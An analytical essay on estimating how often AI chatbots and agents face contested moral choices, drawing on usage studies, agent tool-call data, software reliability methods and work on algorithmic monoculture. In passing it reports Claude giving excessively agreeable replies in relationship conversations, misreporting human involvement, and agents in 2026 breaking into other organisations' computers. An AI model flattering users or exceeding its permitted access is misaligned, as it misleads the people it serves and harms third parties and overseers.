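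To calculate D, however, we need to know how much worse one harm is than another, and people may agree only on which is worse. In the crime studies, people ranked the offences similarly but chose very different sentences for them, though sentences depend on blame as well as harm.

Moderate disagreement about the stakes does not always change the conclusion. In the example with the five grave and agreed cases, D is 4.1% if each contested decision has a weight of 50 and 12.7% if it has a weight of 200. With either weight, people agree about most of what is at stake.

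The defender is therefore right about situations such as theft, violence, dangerous driving and medical mistakes, as long as everyone accepts that the people harmed count morally and disagrees only about how much worse one harm is than another. When people disagree about whether a foetus or a pig counts at all, the weight can change by a factor of thousands, or from zero to something very large. Reporting the level of disagreement about abortion and farming separately is more informative than choosing a weight for them and including them in an average.

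## What decisions AI systems face

To weight situations by frequency or stakes, we need a list of the situations that arise. For an AI system, that list is its decision load, meaning every choice it makes in use, how often each arises, and how much is at stake. The companies that run the largest chatbots have classified samples of what people type into them, and one has also classified samples of the actions its software takes. These companies were studying their own products, and none of the studies aimed to measure moral disagreement.

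### What people ask chatbots

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) analyzes one message from each of a sample of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. To protect privacy, a language model sorted the messages into 24 categories and no person read them.

In June 2025, people with individual accounts sent about 2.6 billion messages a day, and 73% had nothing to do with paid work. By mid-2025, practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice, made up about 29% of messages, while writing and information searches each made up about 24%. Over the whole period, 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection. None of the 24 categories was for moral questions, so a question about whether it is wrong to read a partner's texts could have fallen under relationships, how-to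 advice or "other".

The sample left out users under 18, people who had refused to let OpenAI train on their messages, and conversations users had deleted. People are probably more likely to delete a conversation about an affair than one about a recipe, so the study may understate how often they raise personal matters. The trend toward private use continues in newer data. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the share of work messages fell steadily until December 2025, and that OpenAI found the balance in early 2026 in line with past trends. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the series to September 2026, but still covers only accounts that individuals generally manage themselves.

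Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, came closer to counting explicit moral questions in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). A classifier searched about 639,000 conversations, each with a different user, for people asking what they should do in their own lives, and found about 38,000, or 6%. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance. Ethics was one of the five smaller domains, so it was the main topic of at most about 11% of the guidance conversations, or about 0.7% of all the conversations searched.

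The true number of moral questions could be higher, because the study excluded general questions like "Do children owe their parents care?" and counted only specific ones like "Should I let my father move in?" The classifier also gave each conversation only one domain, so it might have recorded a question about whether to report a colleague's false expenses as a career question, and one about whether to stop a parent's treatment as a health question.

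### Moral choices inside ordinary tasks

People also give chatbots tasks that contain a moral choice they haven't asked about. Chatterji and colleagues gave their classifier "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of a work message. Such a request is counted in the usage statistics only as a writing task, but the user's draft might mention a colleague's illness or accuse her of something the rest of the draft doesn't support. The chatbot can keep the passage, cut it or ask about it, and its choice affects the colleague, who isn't part of the conversation.

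In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) looked for considerations of this kind in Claude's replies. They began with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 (44%) in which the reply depended more on interpretation than on facts. A language model then listed the values that each reply stated or implied. It found at least one value in 98.6% of these conversations.

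Huang and colleagues counted any consideration about how to respond as a value, so the 98.6% figure doesn't measure how often a moral choice came up. The most common values were helpfulness, professionalism, transparency and clarity, and making a cover letter clear, for example, is hardly a moral choice. Other values, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice, are closer to what Gert and his critics argue about, but the study doesn't separate moral values from the rest.

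Claude rarely opposed users' values openly. It strongly resisted them in 3.0% of the subjective conversations, or about 1.3% of the original sample, and steered the user toward another way of seeing the matter in 6.6%. It supported the user's values in 43%, but support can also be a moral choice. When someone describes a quarrel with a partner, the chatbot has only one side of the story. Anthropic judged Claude's replies excessively agreeable in 25% of conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of all guidance conversations. These replies often agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong. The user may only have wanted sympathy, but the reply also took a position on how someone else had behaved.

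#### How much depends on the task

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues at Stanford University (2026) tried to measure the stakes of the tasks people give Claude. Anthropic ran the analysis for them on 249,834 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. A language model rated each task by whether its effects could be undone, who would see the result and how much damage a mistake could do.

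About a third of the conversations (34%) contained no task to rate. Of the rest, the model put 20% in the lowest tier, 24% in the second, 44% in the third (consequential), and 12% in the highest (high-stakes). Of all conversations, about 8% were high-stakes and about 37% were at least consequential. In legal and financial guidance, about 24% were high-stakes.

However, few people would dispute how some high-stakes tasks should be done. A tax return, for example, should be accurate. The ratings are also less certain than the size of the sample suggests. Shao and colleagues checked the model's answers to each question against their own on ten public conversations. The answers matched 56% of the time at first, and the researchers revised the instructions until they matched every time. Even if the model had got a perfect score on ten new conversations that played no part in those revisions, its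 true accuracy could be about 75%.

Anthropic has acknowledged that developers' analyses often answer the developers' questions, and it gave outside groups access to aggregate data partly for that reason. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, safety, confidential information and accuracy, but could not otherwise control what they published. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says the data came only from individual subscribers and free users. It also says that before sharing the Stanford data, Anthropic redacted or removed groups covering 4.28% of conversations because they revealed how users got around its safeguards.

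The appendix also warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even where there is none. Similarly, a classifier that had to identify a moral choice in every conversation would find one even in a request for a pancake recipe, which would inflate any count of embedded moral choices.

### Actions that agents take

An agent is an AI system that can use tools, for example to run code, search a database or send an email. Each use is called a tool call. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls from products that other companies and developers had built on Claude. It labeled 0.8% of the calls as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, and 73% as having a person involved in some way. The 73% figure is an upper bound,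 because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

The 0.8% is a share of tool calls, and the share of tasks that include an irreversible action could be much higher. If a task takes 50 calls and each independently has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance that at least one is irreversible is 1 − 0.992⁵⁰, or about 33%. The real share of such tasks would be lower if irreversible actions cluster in certain tasks, as they probably do. Anthropic couldn't calculate it because it had no reliable way to tell which calls belonged to the same task. For the same reason, tasks with many steps, such as editing a large program, count for more in its sample than tasks with few. Software engineering made up nearly half of all calls.

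Claude also scored each call's risk from 1 to 10. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, and putting software fixes onto live websites averaged 3.6. Other agents watched an inbox and alerted someone to urgent messages. All of these tasks can involve moral choices, such as whom to show a record to, whom to wake at night, or whether to make a repair that might break something else. The study doesn't report what the agents chose or whether people would have chosen the same.

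In a sample of 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude's most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). In 11% of cases, Claude stopped to ask for approval before acting. These figures cover only the times it stopped, so they don't measure how often it should have stopped but didn't. With other developers' agents, a person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. These agents therefore seem to make more of their choices alone on the tasks where a person would find those choices hardest to check.

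Anthropic describes the vast majority of the actions as low-risk, but says that averages can hide the riskiest uses. It also couldn't always tell which actions were real. It didn't know whether the financial trades that agents ordered took place, and it thought many of the apparent data thefts were security tests. The data come from one company in late 2025 and early 2026, and Anthropic expected risky and highly autonomous uses to become more common.

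### How the load differs from a person's

People are more likely to ask for advice when they are unsure, so explicit moral questions are a selected sample of moral situations, as are the disputes that reach a court or a Reddit forum. Suppose 2% of a woman's moral situations are contested, and she is 20 times as likely to ask a chatbot about one of these as about any other. By the formula used earlier for discussion, about 29% of her moral questions will concern contested situations.

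The real effect may be smaller, because the cases people are unsure about are not always the contested ones. A nurse might wonder whether to tell a patient about a minor error even though nearly all her colleagues would say yes, while people with firm views on abortion may never ask about it. Some people also seem to have an answer in mind before they ask. Anthropic found that users pushed back against Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in the other domains.

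This filter affects embedded choices less. Someone who wants a complaint rewritten may not have noticed that it raises a moral question, in which case doubt about it can't be why she asked for help. People still choose which tasks to hand over, and they may want more help with an angry letter than with a thank-you note.

AI systems also face some users who try to make them misbehave. The strong resistance Huang and colleagues recorded tended to occur when people wanted harmful or explicit material, such as hacking techniques. Few shopkeepers get such requests from strangers, and a customer who was refused would find it awkward to return a minute later with a different story. A chatbot user can do this as often as she likes, so a few persistent people can account for many requests.

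Harmful requests don't necessarily increase the share of cases people disagree about. Nearly everyone would refuse to help a stranger steal passwords, so a thousand requests for that help add a thousand cases people agree on. But people who expect a refusal have a reason to disguise what they want. One group of tool calls in the Anthropic study involved code for stealing access keys "disguised as legitimate development features". When a request could come from either a thief or an engineer testing her employer's security, people who agree about theft may still disagree about how suspicious to be.

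Agents can also meet situations that no person has met. A human trader knows whether she is trading real money, but an agent may be unable to tell a live account from a simulation. A chatbot could advise a husband and wife separately about the same quarrel without being able to tell that the two conversations are connected, whereas a friend who spoke to both would know. The same chatbot might give similar advice to thousands of other couples, so a small change in its training could alter all those replies at once. People's agreement about friends, traders and marriage counsellors may not extend to these cases, just as Mira and Jon's years of agreement did not extend to a new drug.

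AI systems also don't face much of ordinary moral life. A chatbot never finds a wallet, passes a knife at dinner or decides what to have for lunch. But its tasks do include other cases that people agree on without discussion. An agent that fills in an expense claim could exaggerate the mileage, and nearly everyone would agree that it shouldn't. To count such cases, we would have to adapt the earlier rule about omissions, which depends on whether a person had something to gain. For an agent, we could ask whether the wrong action would have helped it complete the task or benefited its user.

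### From rates to daily totals

If an AI system has a billion exchanges a day and one in 1,000 contains a contested moral choice, it faces a million such choices a day. If the rate is one in 100,000, it still faces 10,000. At the higher rate, a person who had 50 exchanges a day would face one about every 20 days.

A billion exchanges is a realistic number, since people were sending ChatGPT 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. But a long conversation about one decision contains many exchanges and perhaps only one choice. Shao and colleagues found that high-stakes conversations averaged 12.4 turns and the most trivial ones 6.5, so counting turns gives the average high-stakes conversation nearly twice the weight of one of the most trivial.

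The rate of one in 1,000 is invented, because nobody has published the real one. Nor has anyone published the share of exchanges that contain an embedded moral choice, or measured how much people would disagree about what the system should do in a random sample of them. Nobody knows how many of agents' irreversible actions people would dispute, or how much harm depends on those actions.

Researchers could get a first estimate for chatbots without any company's help by using WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose users agreed to share them. People from several countries could read a random sample of the exchanges and say what each reply should have been, and researchers could then calculate the pairwise disagreement for each exchange. Anthropic found that WildChat leans toward casual and creative use, so the estimate would be of little use for legal advice and even less for agents.

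## Which weighting suits an AI system

An estimate from WildChat would show how many people object to each reply, but combining those results into one figure would require weights, and the right weights depend on the figure's purpose. A company that wants to predict how often its users will object should weight situations by how often they occur. A safety team that wants to limit the harm from moral mistakes should weight situations by how much harm a mistake could do. Someone who asks whether one set of rules can fairly serve people who disagree should look at the contested cases separately, because an average mixes them with cases where nobody needs a compromise.

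Predicting objections also requires a slightly different measure. Pairwise disagreement (D) compares two people, but an objection comes from one person who disagrees with the system. If 70% of users favour a reply and the system gives it, 30% object, although D is 0.42. If the system always sides with the majority, the rate of objections lies between half of D and D. Complaints will be rarer than objections, since users don't notice everything. A low rate of objections doesn't show that the system treats people outside the conversation well, such as the colleague in an HR complaint.

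### Testing in proportion to use

Software engineers face a similar problem, because a program can contain many faults that rarely cause failures. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once every 5,000 years on average. Removing a hundred of these would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. A count of faults is therefore a poor measure of reliability, just as a count of types of moral situation is a poor measure of how often people disagree.

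John Musa, a former Bell Labs manager, recommended drawing up an operational profile, a complete list of the operations a system performs with the probability of each. His example in StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* is a service that forwards phone calls and faxes. Faxes made up 17% of its use, so he assigned them 85 of the 500 test cases.

Laurie Williams (2014), in *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering*, shows why it helps to divide effort by use. Suppose a program has two operations with ten faults each, and one operation accounts for 90% of use. Engineers have ten hours to fix faults, at an hour each. If they divide their time equally, five faults remain in each operation, so the average number remaining, weighted by use, is 5. If they spend nine hours on the busy operation and one on the other, the average falls to 1.8 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9).

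Testing only in proportion to use would neglect rare but very important operations. Recovery from a hardware failure makes up about one in a million of the phone service's operations, so it would get none of the 500 test cases. Musa's method therefore gives extra weight to critical operations, those whose failure would kill people, lose a lot of money or disable much of what the system can do. The engineers would accept 100 failures per million calls from the whole system but only 0.025 from recovery. The ratio is 4,000, so recovery gets 500 × 0.000001 × 4,000 = 2 test cases.

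Developers can apply this method to AI systems by recording frequency and stakes separately and using whichever suits the decision they face. They can also draw up different profiles for different users. Zhao argues that two people running the same program can experience very different reliability because they use it differently. Similarly, a nurse and a programmer bring different moral choices to a chatbot, and an average over all users may describe neither of them.

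If rare cases get extra tests, the results need reweighting to estimate rates, as with the closely divided Reddit posts. Suppose one exchange in 1,000 describes a medical emergency, and a chatbot fails in 20% of emergencies and 1% of other exchanges. If half of the tests are emergencies, the chatbot will fail 10.5% of the tests but only about 1% of exchanges in use. Zhao distinguishes testing that looks for faults from testing that estimates how often a system will fail. Testing a system on philosophers' dilemmas is more like looking for faults.

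A profile also requires data on actual use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) had none, so it simulated a profile from four existing sets of test questions and weighted the subjects by the number of questions in each set. Whoever wrote the questions therefore determines the weights, as in a plain average of survey items. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) instead proposes sorting an agent's logged tasks into kinds and reporting a range of probabilities when the log is short. Its statistical model produces the range by adding a few imaginary tasks to the log and assuming that anywhere from none to all of them are of a given kind. If a log contains 200 tasks, none of them contested, adding two imaginary tasks gives a contested share between 0 and 2/202, or about 1%. For a system with a billion exchanges a day, that means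 between zero and about ten million contested exchanges.

Musa's method works less well for contested cases because it requires people to agree on what a failure is. A forwarded call either reaches the right phone or doesn't, but if half the population thinks a reply is wrong and the other half thinks the alternative is wrong, the system fails half of them whatever it does, and more testing won't change this. Giving critical operations extra weight also requires a measure of the stakes, which people may not share if they disagree about who counts morally. The method works better for cases like the medical emergency, where nearly everyone agrees on what the chatbot should do and how much is at stake.

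### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A test with 1,000 queries will probably miss a behaviour that occurs once in a million, but a system that answers a billion queries a day will produce it about 1,000 times a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict such behaviour from a small test. The method estimates the probability that a query will produce a harmful answer, instead of recording only whether it did. A question about making a poisonous gas might get a refusal almost every time but dangerous instructions once in 10,000 attempts.

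They then extrapolate from the queries with the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the probability that only the most dangerous 1/n of queries exceed. The method assumes that, for large n,

−log Q(n) = C · n⁻ᵏ

and it estimates C and k from the ten most dangerous queries in the test. Suppose the top 1% of queries each have at least a 10⁻⁸ chance of producing the harmful answer, and the top 0.1% have at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has halved, so the forecast halves it again for each further factor of ten, which gives 10⁻² for the top 0.01% and 10⁻¹ for the top 0.001%. Among 100,000 queries we should therefore expect about one that works at least one time in ten, although a test of 1,000 might contain nothing that works more often than one time in several thousand.

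When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the most dangerous of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across a wider range of test sizes, their method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries. Jones and colleagues also point out that a system can be risky even if no single query is. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

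The forecasts assume that people will keep asking the same kinds of question, but someone who wants dangerous instructions may change tactics after a refusal. The researchers also checked the forecasts only on deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test, far short of billions of queries. They also have to know what to look for. In the poisonous gas example, they could search for "bleach", but no keyword shows whether a chatbot was right to advise a woman to tell her dying father about a family secret. The method can help to limit grave harms that people recognise as harms, but it can't determine whether a disputed answer is a mistake.

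### An assistant and an agent

The table gives invented profiles for a chatbot that answers the public and an agent that runs a clinic's office. Ordinary tasks have stakes of 1. On each contested kind of task, 70% of people favour one action and 30% the other, while on the rest the split is 99 to 1.

| | Share of tasks | Stakes of each task | Share of all stakes | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
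| **Assistant: editing and facts** | 96.9% | 1 | 46% | 0.02 |
| **Assistant: advice about a quarrel** | 3.0% | 5 | 7% | 0.42 |
| **Assistant: signs of a medical emergency** | 0.1% | 1,000 | 47% | 0.02 |
| **Agent: searches and routine updates** | 99.0% | 1 | 19% | 0.02 |
| **Agent: who gets the last appointment** | 0.8% | 20 | 3% | 0.42 |
| **Agent: deleting records or sending money** | 0.2% | 2,000 | 78% | 0.02 |

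From these we can calculate the figures for each system.

| | Assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Contested share of tasks** | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| **Contested share of stakes** | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| **D weighted by frequency** | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| **D weighted by stakes** | 4.8% | 3.2% |

If the assistant always does what most people favour, its users object to 1.9% of replies, and about half of these objections concern quarrels. A team that wants fewer objections should therefore work on the assistant's advice about quarrels, even though they make up only 3% of exchanges. A team that wants to prevent serious harm should concentrate on emergencies, and the agent's developers should concentrate on deletions and payments, which are one task in 500 but carry 78% of the stakes. These cases have high stakes, but hardly anyone disputes what the systems should do in them. The same was true of the serious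 incidents of 2026, in which agents did things that nearly everyone would call wrong, such as breaking into other organisations' computers.

The result depends on the stakes we assign to the contested tasks. If bad advice about a quarrel can end a marriage, we might give each such conversation a weight of 50 instead of 5. Quarrels would then account for 43% of the assistant's stakes, and D weighted by stakes would rise to about 19%.

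None of these figures shows what the assistant should tell the couple or who should get the appointment. Giving advice that pleases 70% of people may be the best way to reduce complaints, but the other 30% can still ask why the majority's view should settle their disputes.

### One answer for millions of people

The question is more pressing for an AI system than for an individual adviser. Suppose 60% of experienced nurses would tell a new colleague to report a friend's minor error, and 40% would tell her to speak to the friend first. New nurses who ask around will get both kinds of advice, and both practices will continue in the hospital. If they all ask a chatbot that always gives the majority's answer, they will all be told to report the error. Like a law, the choice of that answer settles thousands of later cases, but it may never be put to a vote.

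Sharing one adviser also changes how mistakes are distributed. If 1,000 independent advisers each advise one client and have a 1% chance of being wrong, about ten clients get bad advice, and almost never more than 20. If one system gives all 1,000 clients the same advice and has a 1% chance of being wrong, the expected number is still ten, but the actual number is either zero or 1,000. The two arrangements are equivalent under frequency weighting, but someone who wants to limit the worst outcome should prefer independent advisers.

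Researchers call this dependence on a single algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", and have mostly studied it in hiring and lending. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan's result that everyone can end up worse off when many firms adopt the same algorithm, even if it is better than each firm's alternatives, because the firms then make the same mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes evidence that systems built on shared components tend to reject the same individuals. Using several chatbots may therefore restore less variety than people would hope. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* also describes an experiment with coordination games in which language models kept making similar choices even when they would have earned more by differing, while human players learned to differ.

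Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think people have exaggerated the dangers of shared algorithms, including the danger that a job candidate rejected by one firm will be rejected by every firm that uses the same algorithm. If 90 firms each hire a different candidate from a pool of 100, ten people will be without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. The runner-up at one firm can also get the job at the next, since the winner is no longer available. They add that a shared algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and correct.

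The argument about jobs doesn't carry over to moral advice, because there is no fixed number of nurses who can report a friend. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if each firm hired everyone above a fixed score, more candidates would get jobs under a variety of algorithms. Advice is closer to that case, since each nurse gets her answer regardless of what the others hear. Their point about correction still applies, though. If a chatbot gives bad advice about reporting errors, its developer can find the pattern and change it for everyone, which would be very hard to do with thousands of separate advisers.

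Hedden and Raghavan find a different objection more persuasive: variety helps people learn. Different algorithms can draw on different information, and firms that all use the same one may never try an unfamiliar kind of candidate. Likewise, if no nurse ever speaks to her friend first, the hospital can't find out whether that works better. They reply that one system could combine many algorithms and do at least as well as those algorithms do separately, but they are unsure whether this is practical.

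A chatbot could preserve the mixture of views by giving 60% of nurses one answer and 40% the other at random. But two nurses with the same problem could get opposite advice for no reason that either could accept. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) cites research showing that people strongly dislike randomness in automated decisions. Giving both nurses the arguments on each side would preserve the mixture better, because each could decide for herself.

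### Agreeing on how to handle a disagreement

People who disagree about assisted dying might agree that a chatbot should present both sides, leave the decision to the user or decline to give an opinion. Where this second-order agreement exists, one policy can serve both groups without adopting either group's answer.

Pamela Robinson's *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (2023) gives the example of a seatbelt law. Some people think the law is morally required because it saves lives, and others think it violates people's freedom. The two groups might agree to settle the matter by a vote, but they might also disagree about whether to vote, and then about how to resolve that disagreement. The designers of an AI system therefore have to start from some rule that not everybody accepts.

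OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) provides some evidence about how far people agree on what a chatbot should do. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each read 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible replies to each. One of OpenAI's models ranked the same replies according to the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. On average, people agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on principles such as honesty, fairness and expressing uncertainty, but weaker on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

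OpenAI doesn't specify whether the 80% refers to comparisons between two replies. If it does, guessing would have achieved 50%, and two randomly chosen participants would have agreed on at least 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of comparisons, so pairwise disagreement would have been at most 0.32. That would be fairly low for requests that OpenAI had chosen because people might reasonably differ about them. But OpenAI's model had learned from data on human preferences, so it may have interpreted the document in a way people were likely to approve of. All the participants could read English, and none of them saw the document itself.

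The study also doesn't measure second-order agreement directly. A participant may prefer a reply because it handles a dispute fairly or because it favours her side. To tell which, researchers would need to ask people first for their own view of the matter and then how a chatbot should handle it. They should also report the results for each side separately. If 80% of participants want a balanced reply about assisted dying, that could be 80% of each side, or everyone on one side and only 60% on the other.

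#### Voting, weighing and hard choices

Pamela Robinson distinguishes three kinds of solution for cases where people disagree about how to handle a dispute. A moral solution applies a theory or principle, such as human rights, with little regard for who believes what. A compromise solution combines people's views, for example by a vote. An epistemic solution treats their views as evidence about what is right and considers how bad each possible mistake would be.

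Suppose a club asks an agent to decide whether to spend its savings on a trip or give them to charity. Nine-tenths of the members think they have no duty to give. The others think that taking the trip would be 20 times as bad as giving it up for nothing. A vote, which counts every member equally, favours the trip. But an agent using the epistemic solution treats the share of members who hold each view as the probability that the view is right, so it gives the money away, because 0.1 × 20 = 2 is greater than 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The epistemic solution therefore has the same weakness as stakes weighting, because a few people with extreme views can determine the result.

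Pamela Robinson considers moral solutions the weakest, because they either impose one theory or depend on agreement that may not exist. She recommends choosing whichever of the others carries less risk of serious moral error in the case at hand. This is sensible advice for a case like the club's, where the members can at least see what each method would do. But people who disagree about the case will often disagree about the risk too, and she accepts that designers can't avoid some contentious choices.

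The philosopher Ruth Chang proposes that AI systems should involve a person in hard choices. In her view, sometimes neither of two options is better, yet they aren't equally good. Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a musician might face such a choice. If the careers were equally good, an extra £100 a year for the lawyer would make law the better choice, but it doesn't. An AI system could work out the easy cases, but in a hard one the person would have to decide what to stand for.

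This suits decisions about the user's own life. But people aren't always unsure about contested cases, so a system that consulted them only when they were unsure might never ask those with firm views on abortion. When a decision affects other people, it also matters who gets asked. If an agent asks a landlord whether to evict a family that has fallen behind on the rent, he decides for the tenants too.

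### When the agent has to act

A chatbot can decline to take a side more easily than an agent can. The clinic's agent can't allocate the last appointment by presenting both sides. If it does nothing, a patient still loses the appointment, which goes to whoever rings next or to nobody.

A chatbot's refusal can also favour one side. Refusing to explain how to use contraceptives, for example, suits people who object to them. Presenting both sides assumes that both are worth presenting, which people may dispute when the subject is a conspiracy theory.

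Second-order agreement for agents therefore has to cover how to act as well as what to say. Patients who would each argue for their own case might accept a rule that appointments go by medical need, with a lottery between patients whose need is equal. The clinic could publish the rule in advance and let patients challenge it, which would be fairer than leaving the agent to settle each case by a standard nobody had seen. Where no such rule exists, the agent can ask staff or choose the option that is easiest to undo. But neither may be possible if the agent notices at two in the morning that a prescription looks wrong and the patient is due to take that medicine at three.
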